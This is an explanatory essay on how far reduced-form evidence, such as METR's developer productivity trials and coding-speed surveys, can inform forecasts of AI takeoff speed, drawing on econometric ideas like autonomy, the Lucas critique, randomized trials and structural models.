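# What reduced-form evidence can and cannot tell us about AI takeoff speed

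## What is takeoff speed, and what kinds of evidence bear on it?

AI takeoff speed is how quickly AI capabilities rise once AI does a large part of AI research. Progress could accelerate because better AI systems could find ways to build still better ones. If this feedback is weak, progress stays near its present pace or slows down, but if it is strong, several generations of progress could fit into a short period. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect such rapid progress to strain labor markets and regulators and to leave less time for putting safeguards in place.

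Measurements of how much AI speeds up technical work disagree widely. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, though they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. A year later, 349 technical workers told METR (2026) in a survey that AI multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, and their speed by 3. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5-fold to 13-fold for seven METR staff on the tasks they gave to an AI that writes and runs code. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contributors merged eight times as much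 code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) calculated that this means each researcher's effective output has more than doubled, if the new lines are as good as the old ones.

Models of takeoff take numbers like these as inputs, and their outputs vary even more. In the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress can fizzle out, grow at a constant rate or speed up on its own, depending on a few parameters. By their rough calibration, feedback is still too weak for progress to speed up on its own, but it is getting stronger. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues from the empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. The two claims are compatible, because the first is about today and AI has not yet automated AI research. In a METR note on the Cunningham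 paper, two of its authors wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Takeoff speed and timelines

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI gets from one milestone to a later one. A *timelines* forecast instead gives the date of a single milestone, such as the year in which AI can do all the coding at an AI company. If AI automates AI research in 2028 and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) arrives in 2043, the timeline to automation is short but the takeoff is slow. If automation comes in 2043 and superintelligence in 2044, the timeline is long but the takeoff is fast.

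A deliberately simple model from METR (2026) is meant to predict the time until AI can replace programmers or outdo human AI researchers. It is not meant to predict the time from there to superintelligence, because it does not treat research judgment and software engineering as separate skills. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both periods, from full automation of coding through to superintelligence.

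Authors define the start and end of takeoff differently, and the choice changes the answer a lot. Tom Davidson, who built an early formal model of takeoff in 2023, starts it at AI that could readily perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by their economic value, and ends it at 100%. Assuming that the endpoint comes before 2100, Davidson put the probability of a takeoff of under three years at about 50%, and of one under a year at about 25%. These probabilities fell to about 30% and 10% when Davidson measured from 20% to 100% of the tasks *in AI research* instead. They fell because companies will probably automate AI research ahead of the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work, it would be doing more than a fifth of AI research, and progress would already have sped up. Davidson's best guess for the time from 100% to superintelligence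 was less than a year.

Davidson's model therefore gives three reasonable takeoff speeds, depending on the start and end points chosen, and a figure means very little without them. The milestones concern what AI could do, not how quickly firms put it to use, which Davidson expected to take longer in most of the economy.

### Reduced-form evidence and structural models

*Reduced-form evidence* is a relationship between observable quantities, measured without modeling the mechanism that produces it. A *structural model* specifies the mechanism, with parameters meant to stay fixed when conditions change.

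A household that records its gas use and the outdoor temperature every day for a winter might find that each degree colder adds one cubic meter of gas a day. This is reduced-form evidence, and it may be enough to forecast next winter's bill. It doesn't help predict how insulating the walls would change gas use, because the walls were uninsulated on every day recorded.

The family needs a structural model for that. Suppose daily gas use equals the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, multiplied by the heat the house loses per degree and divided by the boiler's efficiency. When it is 20 degrees inside and 5 outside, the house burns 15 cubic meters of gas a day. Insulation that halves the heat loss per degree would cut this to 7.5, and lowering the thermostat to 18 without insulating would cut it to 13. The family can calculate both figures without trying either change.

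Whether the figures are right is another matter. The 7.5 holds only if the boiler is as efficient in an insulated house as in a drafty one. That property, of staying the same when the conditions around it change, is *invariance*, and the family has assumed it. They also had to get the heat loss from somewhere, and they got it from the notebook. A structural model is therefore no substitute for measurement. It is a way of stating which measured things should stay put while others move, and it fails if that statement is wrong. (Economists know the danger of trusting the notebook after the walls have changed as the Lucas critique.)

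The slowdown in the trial, the gains in the survey, the transcripts and the code counts, and the trends in test scores are all reduced-form evidence. They come from workplaces where people still directed the research. The question here is about what happens when AI research is fully automated, and none of the records cover that condition.

### The core feedback loop

Structural models of takeoff are attempts to write out a three-link loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

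Better algorithms make AI more capable. Researchers usually measure this progress by *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Training compute is the computing power used to produce a finished model. Cunningham and colleagues offer a simple version of this measure. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 per year. Training compute and data also raise capability, so a company can get a better model from more chips without any new ideas.

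More capable AI adds to research effort. That effort comes from human researchers, AI workers and *experiment compute*, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. AI workers are running copies of a model, so their number depends on how many chips a company sets aside for them, and their quality depends on how good the model is. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. The *labor uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' effective work when experiment compute is held fixed. Of the three links, Cunningham and colleagues consider the one from capability to effort the hardest to measure, because it depends on how intelligence turns into research, which nobody understands well.

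Research produces better algorithms, and each discovery can make the next one easier, by supplying tools, or harder, by using up the easy ideas. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the second effect has been larger, and steady progress has required more and more research. If AI research is like those industries, the extra effort that AI supplies has to keep growing just to keep progress steady.

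The feedback loop in AI software is part of wider loops. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, treat it as the classic scenario and distinguish it from two others. The fullest model of Cunningham and colleagues also includes economic loops, in which more capable AI raises revenue or economic output, which pays for more chips and data. They expect these loops to be slower.

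### Elasticities and production functions

How fast the loop runs depends on how strongly each quantity responds to the one before it. An *elasticity* measures this response as the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with other inputs held fixed. If 1% more researchers with the same computers produce 0.5% more research, the elasticity is 0.5. The elasticity of $Y$ with respect to $X$ is $\partial \log Y / \partial \log X$, and if $Y = X^a$, it equals $a$ at every value of $X$.

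Elasticities are convenient for analyzing feedback loops because they multiply along a chain. If 1% better algorithms make AI 2% more capable, and 1% more capable AI adds 0.3% to research effort, then 1% better algorithms add 0.6% to research effort. Progress accelerates by itself when the response around the loop is strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns.

A second number, the *elasticity of substitution* (usually written $\sigma$), measures how easily one input can replace another. (Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent.) Taxis and drivers have a $\sigma$ near zero because a second taxi is useless to a firm with one driver, so the scarcer input limits output. Two brands of the same fuel have a very high $\sigma$.

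Economists use *production functions* to describe how inputs combine to produce an output, and three of these functions recur in work on takeoff. Let $L$ be research labor, human and AI together, $E$ be experiment compute, and $R$ be the research effort they produce. $L$, $E$ and $R$ all start at 1, and in each example $L$ rises tenfold while $E$ stays constant.

The *Leontief* function is $R = \min(L, E)$, with $\sigma = 0$. Ten times the labor gives $\min(10, 1) = 1$. Output doesn't rise because the new researchers have to wait for computers.

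The *Cobb-Douglas* function with equal weights is $R = L^{0.5}E^{0.5}$, with $\sigma = 1$. With $E$ fixed, ten times the labor multiplies $R$ by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Each addition of labor raises $R$ by less than the one before, but $R$ has no upper limit.

The *CES* ("constant elasticity of substitution") function is $R = (0.5L^{\rho} + 0.5E^{\rho})^{1/\rho}$, where $\rho = (\sigma - 1)/\sigma$. It lets $\sigma$ take any value, and becomes the Leontief function as $\sigma$ approaches 0 and Cobb-Douglas as $\sigma$ approaches 1. Ten times the labor gives an $R$ of about 1.8 when $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 4.3 when $\sigma = 2$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, no amount of labor can raise $R$ above 2.

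| Labor multiplied by | Leontief | CES, σ = 0.5 | Cobb-Douglas | CES, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

With 10% more labor, every function except Leontief produces the same result to two decimal places, so a researcher who had watched a laboratory grow by 10% could hardly tell them apart. If labor grew a thousandfold, as it might with large numbers of AI workers, the two CES versions would differ by a factor of 133. Much of the disagreement between takeoff models comes from this divergence at large increases in labor.

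### Two scales for AI capability

Measuring takeoff also requires a scale for capability. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A single benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, avoids this problem by comparing models tested on several of the same benchmarks to work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. A model then scores higher for doing well on the harder ones.

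Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the index's scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On Epoch AI's list, GPT-4 (March 2023) has 126 points and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) has 162.

The *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has over a hundred software tasks and has timed skilled professionals on most of them. It runs an AI on the same tasks, fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, that is about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

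This does not mean that GPT-5 can work alone for two hours, or do any job that takes a person two hours. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and the people METR timed were unfamiliar with them, like new hires. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

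Neither scale marks the point where AI takes over AI research, so a trend on either one does not show where takeoff would begin. What counts as speeding up also depends on the scale. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like this. For example, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7. A straight line on Epoch AI's chart then represents exponential growth in capability, even though the models and test results are the same.

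### Help, automation and acceleration

People arguing about takeoff often conflate the claims that AI helps AI research, that AI has fully automated it, and that AI progress accelerates by itself.

It is now hard to dispute that AI helps with AI research, whatever the size of the speedup, and Cunningham and colleagues note that AI has long had feedback loops of some kind. *Automation* is much more demanding. They define it as AI that can autonomously make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Even then, a company might keep employing people because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress speeds up without any growth in human researchers or compute. They reserve *intelligence explosion* for the extreme mathematical case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

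In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion." Cunningham and colleagues answer that an explosion may not follow. Automated researchers could run short of easy ideas, or spend their time waiting for experiments, as in the Leontief column of the table. Acceleration depends on how strong the feedback is, and the feedback could become strong enough before research is fully automated.

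The phrase "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion because people define it differently. According to METR, Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk are among those who use it for any feedback from AI to its own improvement, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it for fully autonomous improvement, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. An eightfold rise in code per day at Anthropic is enough to meet Karpathy's definition, but it doesn't establish whether growth is faster than exponential, as Lambert's requires.

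## When does a measured relationship hold outside its sample?

A household's record of gas use and outdoor temperature predicts next winter's bill well, as long as nobody insulates the walls. Economists fitting equations to national statistics in the late 1930s also found that a measured relationship could fail when the conditions behind it changed. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch discussed this problem in a 1938 memorandum on Jan Tinbergen's work for the League of Nations. Trygve Haavelmo borrowed Frisch's term, *autonomy*, and defined it in 1944 in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*.

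### Autonomy

Haavelmo's example is a car on a flat, dry road. Someone presses the gas pedal to different depths and records the top speed at each. The resulting relationship may be very accurate, and it may be all a driver needs to hold a given speed on that road. But it doesn't explain how the car works, and it can fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold when the engine wears out, because each describes one part of the mechanism regardless of what the other parts are doing.

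Haavelmo defines a relationship's degree of autonomy as the share of the economy's conceivable structures in which it holds. The pedal relationship holds only for this engine, these gears and this road, so its autonomy is low. Haavelmo calls a relationship formed by combining two others *confluent*. It depends on both and can't be more autonomous than either.

A confluent relationship can fit every past observation and still fail when someone intervenes. Suppose two quantities have both grown linearly, $x = nt$ and $y = mt$, where $t$ is time. Then $y = (m/n)x$ fits all the data and will keep fitting for as long as both trends last. But if someone sets $x$ directly, $x$ no longer follows the trend that produced the equation, and there is no reason to expect $y$ to change with it. Haavelmo wrote that the past persistence of such a relationship "would not mean anything in this new situation."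 A different mechanism could produce an equation of the same form that does survive intervention. The equation alone can't distinguish the two cases. That takes a hypothesis about the mechanism, which is why Haavelmo called the search for autonomous relationships an art.

Very simple relationships deserve some suspicion because they may omit factors that matter outside the sample. Haavelmo distinguishes a factor's *potential influence*, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its *factual influence*, which is how much it contributed to the variation in a particular set of data. On a flat road, the gradient has no factual influence on a car's speed, but any hill would show that its potential influence is large. An economist who finds that a variable adds nothing to the fit will be tempted to drop it, and may lose the variable that would have explained a later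 break in the relationship.

The order of events can matter too. Someone who cuts back on coffee when its price rises may get used to drinking less, and still buy less than before when the price comes back down. Each purchase then comes from a different demand curve, and a curve drawn through all of them can't predict the response to the next price change. Haavelmo thought economists could sometimes fix this by adding the buyer's starting position to the equation, but that they would have to try it to see whether it worked.

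A parameter may carry over into new conditions even when a forecast does not. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* includes one speaker's hypothetical example of an economy that changes regime while one parameter keeps its value. The average $y$ for a given $x$ can then change even though the parameter does not. Likewise, a house that gets a new boiler loses as much heat per degree as before, but it burns a different amount of gas on an equally cold day.

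### Marschak's maxim

Many policy questions require only some combination of a model's structural parameters, and that combination is often much easier to estimate than the individual parameters. Jacob Marschak made this point in 1953, and Heckman (2010) named it Marschak's maxim in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*. The combination must still be invariant to the policy in question. In the original usage that Heckman describes, "structural" always meant invariant to a particular class of interventions, so an equation could be called structural only relative to such a class.

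The household can follow the maxim. It can work out the ratio of heat loss to boiler efficiency from its notebook, but not either number separately. That ratio is enough to judge the effect of a lower thermostat or better insulation. To judge the effect of replacing the boiler with electric heaters, the household would need the heat loss by itself, which it can't get from the notebook.

*Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006) considers a government that wants to know how a wage subsidy would change working hours but has never paid one. Let a worker's chosen hours be $h = \varphi(w, A)$, where $w$ is the wage and $A$ is income from assets. A subsidy that multiplies the wage by $\tau$ changes the worker's budget exactly as a higher wage would, so hours under the subsidy are $\varphi(\tau w, A)$. To predict what a worker on $10 an hour would do with a 20% subsidy, an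 economist can look at unsubsidized workers with the same asset income who earn $12. The economist doesn't need to know workers' preferences between money and leisure, or even write down a formula for them.

Todd and Wolpin's method depends on three assumptions. The subsidy must affect people only through their budgets, not through stigma or pride that changes how they trade work against leisure. Workers earning $12 must have the same taste for work as workers earning $10. Finally, the data must include workers earning $12. The method makes no prediction for workers whose subsidized wage would be higher than any wage in the data, which seems right.

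### The Lucas critique

Unlike Haavelmo's car, people change their behavior when they learn that a policy has changed. Robert Lucas built an argument on this in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). His main target was the *Phillips curve*, the tendency for unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. Forecasting models of the time included such a curve, and their simulations implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas wrote that this idea had gone "from obvious fallacy to cornerstone of the theory of economic policy."

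Lucas shows how the same curve can appear in the data when no lasting trade-off exists. Each seller sees the price in their own market but not the general price level. They want to produce more if their own price has risen relative to everyone else's, and no more than usual if all prices have gone up together. Let $p$ be the logarithm of the general price level, which sellers expect to be $\bar{p}$, give or take a variance of $\sigma^2$. Each market's own price differs from $p$ by a random amount with variance $\tau^2$ (no relation to the subsidy above). A seller who sees a surprisingly high price has to guess how much of the surprise is local, and the best guess is the fraction

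$$\theta = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}.$$

If $\beta$ measures how strongly supply responds to relative prices, then averaging over all markets gives

$$y = y_n + \theta\beta\,(p - \bar{p}),$$

where $y$ is output and $y_n$ is its normal level, both in logarithms. Output is above normal only when prices are higher than sellers expected.

Now suppose inflation varies randomly around an average of $\pi$, and sellers know this. They expect this year's price level to be last year's plus $\pi$, so the surprise is simply inflation minus $\pi$:

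$$y - y_n = \theta\beta\,(\text{inflation} - \pi).$$

Suppose $\pi = 2\%$, $\beta = 1$ and the variances are equal, so that $\theta\beta = 0.5$. Output is 1% above normal in years with 4% inflation, normal in years with 2%, and 1% below normal in years with 0%. An economist who plots these years gets a straight line, with the output gap always 1 percentage point less than half the inflation rate. The line is stable and forecasts well.

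If a government holds inflation at 6% and the policy takes sellers by surprise, output will be 2% above normal in the first year, as the line predicts. The line predicts the same gain every year after that, but once sellers expect 6%, the gap is $0.5 \times (6 - 6) = 0$. The intercept depends on sellers' expectations, so it has moved from −1 to −3. The slope may also change. If the new policy makes the price level harder to predict, so that $\sigma^2$ becomes three times $\tau^2$, sellers attribute less of any price rise to their own market, $\theta$ falls to 0.25, and the slope halves.

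Adding past inflation to the equation doesn't help. If inflation is persistent, with a fraction $\rho$ of last year's rate carrying over to this year, the fitted coefficients on current and past inflation add up to $\theta\beta(1-\rho)$. That sum is positive and looks like a long-run trade-off. Economists had tested Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps's hypothesis that permanently higher inflation leaves average unemployment unchanged by simulating such equations, and it had failed every time. By Lucas's argument, the hypothesis would have failed those tests even if it were true.

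Lucas calculated how large the error could be in one case, using estimates by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson of how tax credits affect firms' equipment purchases. Hall and Jorgenson treated each change in the credit as permanent, but a government fighting a recession wants firms to think the credit is temporary, so that they hurry to buy. Lucas assumed a capital cost of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year. Under those assumptions, a credit that is off for five years on average, and then on for one, raises firms' desired capital about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit calculation implies. In the most extreme case, the factor is about 7. Lucas expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce these ratios somewhat, but not to make the problem small.

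Accurate short-term forecasts don't show that an equation will hold under a new policy. Forecasters in Lucas's day rarely used data from before 1947, and when their recent errors all ran in one direction, they shifted the equation's intercept to compensate. Lucas didn't blame them for this, because it improved the forecasts. But the need to keep adjusting a parameter is evidence that it isn't fixed, and simulating a new policy many years ahead requires assuming that it is.

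The Lucas critique shows that a relationship can break, but not when or by how much. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith examined wages and prices in the United Kingdom from 1857 to 1987 and in the United States from 1892 to 1987. As Lucas would have predicted, they found sizable shifts in the wage equations when the behavior of inflation changed. The two largest shifts coincided with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the collapse of the Bretton Woods system of exchange rates in the late 1960s. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard examined the change in US monetary policy of October 1979, when the Federal Reserve set out to bring inflation down. Blanchard found little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but a substantial effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates.

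Lucas thought economists could still predict the effects of a policy change when the government follows a known rule and people understand it. They can try to estimate how behavior depends on the rule, then work out what a different rule would do. This doesn't work for a string of unannounced, one-off decisions, because nobody knows how people will interpret them.

### What a randomized trial identifies

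Randomized trials avoid many of these modeling problems, but only for the setting in which they are run. An estimate has *internal validity* if it is right, apart from chance error, about the people and conditions in the study, and *external validity* if it is also right about others. A trial assigns a treatment at random, so any other differences between the treated and untreated groups are due to chance, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the treatment's average effect. Todd and Wolpin, who build structural models, grant in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2023) that a well-run trial does this under minimal assumptions.

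Random assignment doesn't make a trial's participants representative of other people. Suppose a training course raises yearly earnings by $1,000 for people without a degree and by nothing for graduates. A trial with equal numbers of both finds an average effect of $500. In a city where only a tenth of people lack a degree, the same course would raise average earnings by $100. Both figures are correct, but they are averages over different mixes of people. METR's 19% slowdown is likewise an average for the programmers in its trial. Volunteers may also be unusual in ways that nobody records. For example, Heckman points out that people who dislike risk may refuse to enter a trial.

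A program's measured effect also depends on prices and on the program's design. A rent subsidy that leads families to move when rents are low may have no effect when rents are high. Because trials are expensive, most test a single version of a program for a limited time. Todd and Wolpin consider this narrow scope the most important limitation for policy designers, who want to compare many versions before paying for any of them.

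A relationship measured on a few people may also fail to hold when everyone is treated. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work in a town with 500 vacancies, so half of them find jobs. A trial coaches ten of them in interview technique, and six are hired. That is an effect of 10 percentage points, which would be statistically significant in a large enough trial. If the town then coaches everyone, there are still 500 vacancies and half still find jobs. Coaching helped people in the trial by giving them an advantage over other applicants, which everyone can't have at once. Economists call these *general equilibrium effects*, because they come from markets adjusting to what everybody does. Real labor markets are less rigid than this, and firms might create jobs if applicants improved. But a trial that treats only a few people can't show how much the market would adjust, even if it is repeated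 many times.

### Testing predictions

An economist can check whether a model's parameters are invariant by forecasting the effect of a change before it happens. Daniel McFadden did this in the 1970s with BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco, and described the result in *Access Magazine* (2002). His team surveyed travelers in 1972 and 1973, and used the choices people made before BART existed to predict how they would travel to work afterward. The team interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975, when the trains were running.

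| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |

The official forecast had been that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden had chosen BART in advance as an "acid test" of whether the method could forecast demand for a new way to travel, which makes the result more impressive than a success found in hindsight. The method assumes that commuters weigh the features of each option, such as time and cost, and a new train is a new combination of familiar features. Still, the near-perfect figure for BART was probably partly luck, since the model overestimated bus travel by more than a fifth, even though people had been using buses for decades.

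The same family of models can also fail badly. Todd and Wolpin recall McFadden's own warning, the red bus and blue bus problem. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a blue bus, and the company then introduces red buses that are identical except for the paint. The simplest version of the model treats red buses as a separate option and predicts that a third of commuters will choose each, so the share who drive falls from a half to a third just because some buses are a different color. The model fits the original data well and goes wrong only when a new option closely resembles an old one.

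Todd and Wolpin's own test used PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began in 1997 and paid parents whose children attended school. School had been free, so there were no differences in its price from which to estimate a response. But going to school had a cost, the wage that the child could have earned instead. Write the family's consumption as $c = y + w(1-s)$, where $y$ is the parents' income, $w$ is the child's potential wage, and $s$ is 1 if the child attends school and 0 if not. Adding a school subsidy of $\tau$ gives

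$$c = y + w(1-s) + \tau s = (y + \tau) + (w - \tau)(1-s).$$

A family with an income of 100, a child who could earn 30, and a school subsidy of 10 faces the same choice as an unsubsidized family with an income of 110 and a child who could earn 20. Researchers can therefore use differences in child wages in place of the missing differences in the price of school.

The government had introduced the program as a randomized experiment, so Todd and Wolpin could estimate a model of schooling and fertility from untreated households alone and compare its predictions with the effects measured in the trial. They report that the model forecast those effects well. They then used it to evaluate subsidy schedules that the trial hadn't tested, and found one that should produce more schooling at a similar cost. Leaving the treated families out of the estimation matters because economists usually revise a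 structural model until it fits, so a good fit to data they have already seen is weak evidence. Randomization also makes a bad forecast informative, because the two groups don't differ systematically in unobserved ways and the error must come from the model.

The test is still limited, because the treated and untreated families lived in the same country at the same time, and the model took child wages as given. A program large enough to pull many children out of work might raise wages for those who remained, and some who had left might then return.

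Robert LaLonde's 1986 study did a great deal to discredit estimates made without experiments. LaLonde tried to reproduce the measured effect of a randomized job training program, the National Supported Work Demonstration, using standard statistical methods that don't require a randomized control group. The methods gave results that differed from one another and were far from the trial's. James Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that many of the models should have been ruled out before the comparison, because they didn't fit data from before the program started. Accounts differ on how well this defense works. Heckman writes that the models that passed such a check closely matched the trial, while Todd and Wolpin write that the check narrowed the estimates but still left a wide range. Todd and Wolpin's more cautious summary is probably safer, since Heckman was judging his own paper.

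### The dispute over structural models

LaLonde's result helped split applied economics into two camps. In 2010, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke announced a "credibility revolution", the growing use of trials and of *natural experiments*, where some accident or rule assigns a treatment almost as a lottery would. They regard structural models as too complicated to be credible, and they have good reasons. Structural estimates depend on assumptions about functional forms and the distribution of unobserved factors, which researchers often choose for convenience. Heckman, who is sympathetic to structural work, concedes that older estimates of how unions affect wages or how taxes affect working hours were sometimes absurd, and that complex models are hard for others to check.

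Defenders of structural models, including Kenneth Wolpin and Michael Keane, argue mainly that most policy questions concern something that hasn't happened yet, and that a trial of one program can't by itself predict the effect of a different one. Attanasio (2018), in *Structural Modelling in Policymaking*, says a model lets researchers predict the effects of a modified policy or of an existing policy in a new place, and combine evidence from several studies. Heckman adds that people who don't state their assumptions still make them. Someone who applies a trial's result to another city assumes that the effect is the same there, and would have to defend that assumption if they wrote it down.

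The evidence above supports each camp's criticism of the other. Trials are the better source for what a treatment did. Predicting the effect of an untried treatment requires some sort of model, but the model is much more trustworthy if it has passed a test like McFadden's or Todd and Wolpin's. Most structural models have not been tested this way.

### Sufficient statistics

Raj Chetty's 2009 survey describes a compromise in the spirit of Marschak's maxim. The economist writes down a structural model, uses it to find the few elasticities that determine the answer to a specific question, and then estimates only those, with a trial if possible. These elasticities are called *sufficient statistics* for the question because knowing the rest of the model would not change the answer.

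Suppose workers earn 100 in total and pay 40% of it in tax, and the government raises the rate to 41%. If nobody changed their behavior, the government would gain 1 and workers would lose 1. But people work slightly less. This hardly affects their own well-being, because they had already chosen the hours that suited them best, and a small change from the best choice makes almost no difference (the *envelope theorem*). The government, however, loses 40% of any earnings that disappear. If the elasticity of earnings with respect to the share that workers keep is 0.3, earnings fall by about 0.5 and revenue by 0.2. Workers therefore lose 1 while the government gains 0.8, and the difference is the economic cost of the tax rise. An economist can calculate this cost without knowing whether people cut their hours or turned down promotions.

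According to *The Policy Elasticity* (2023), a single causal effect, that of people's responses on the government's budget, is sufficient in a broad class of models in which taxes are the only existing distortion. This condition rules out, for example, an industry that pollutes without paying for the damage. The argument also covers only *marginal* (very small) policy changes. If the government in the example raised the tax rate from 40% to 80%, extrapolating from the first percentage point would suggest 32 in extra revenue. With a constant elasticity of 0.3, the true gain is about 17.5, because earnings drop to 72. Even that figure depends on people who keep a fifth of their pay responding with the same elasticity as people who keep three-fifths, and a study of small tax changes around 40% cannot show whether they do. Estimating the effect of an 80% rate therefore still requires a model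 of how people choose to work.

### A checklist

Before carrying a measured relationship into new conditions, it is worth asking four questions about it.

1. **Is the change inside the observed range?** The combination of inputs has to be in the range, and not just each input separately. If two quantities have always risen together, the data contain no case of one rising alone.
2. **Do people or firms re-optimize in response?** If they do, look for expectations hidden in the coefficients, and for markets that will adjust once everyone responds at the same time.
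3. **Does the mechanism itself change?** A relationship that combines several steps can fail when any one of them does. Factors that have barely moved so far are easy to overlook.
4. **Has the relationship predicted anything new?** A forecast made before the outcome was known counts for much more than a good fit, though mainly for changes similar to the one it forecast.

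## What do task speedup studies measure?

METR's early 2025 trial tested AI tools that are now nearly two years old, so its finding of a 19% slowdown is out of date. The trial's design is still worth knowing in detail because METR tried to get around its problems in later studies.

### The 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks they planned to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers were paid $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks averaging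 two hours each, 136 of them with AI allowed.

The trial estimated the percentage change in completion time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1.$$

The answer was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. (The raw averages differ by 34%. By chance, the AI tasks were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the estimate corrects for this.)

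Because the developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't change what counted as a task. On the tasks with AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so counting lines would have shown a large productivity gain in the same data.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated the saving at 20%. Outside experts were further off, with an average forecast of 39% among 34 economists and 38% among 54 machine learning specialists. The developers did predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts correlated with actual times at about 0.6, but they misjudged how AI affected those times.

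The developers were also free to ignore AI on tasks where it was allowed. If they had cared only about time and had known how much of it AI would save or add, having the option could not have slowed them down. Since it did, they must have misjudged the tools or wanted something other than speed. Some of them did say that working with AI took less effort.

Screen recordings showed the developers spending less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their code and the size and complexity of the projects. Neither of these would apply to a newcomer starting a small program from scratch.

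An earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, came much closer to those conditions. Freelancers wrote a simple web server, and those with Copilot finished 56% faster, with a confidence interval of 21% to 89%. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that these participants estimated their speedup at only about 35%. People can underestimate the speedup from AI as well as overestimate it, so no single discount can correct their estimates.

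### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that when they could use AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (with an interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR distrusted the figures mainly because some tasks and people were missing from them.

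Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Random assignment can't correct for any of this, because these developers and tasks were excluded before it took place.

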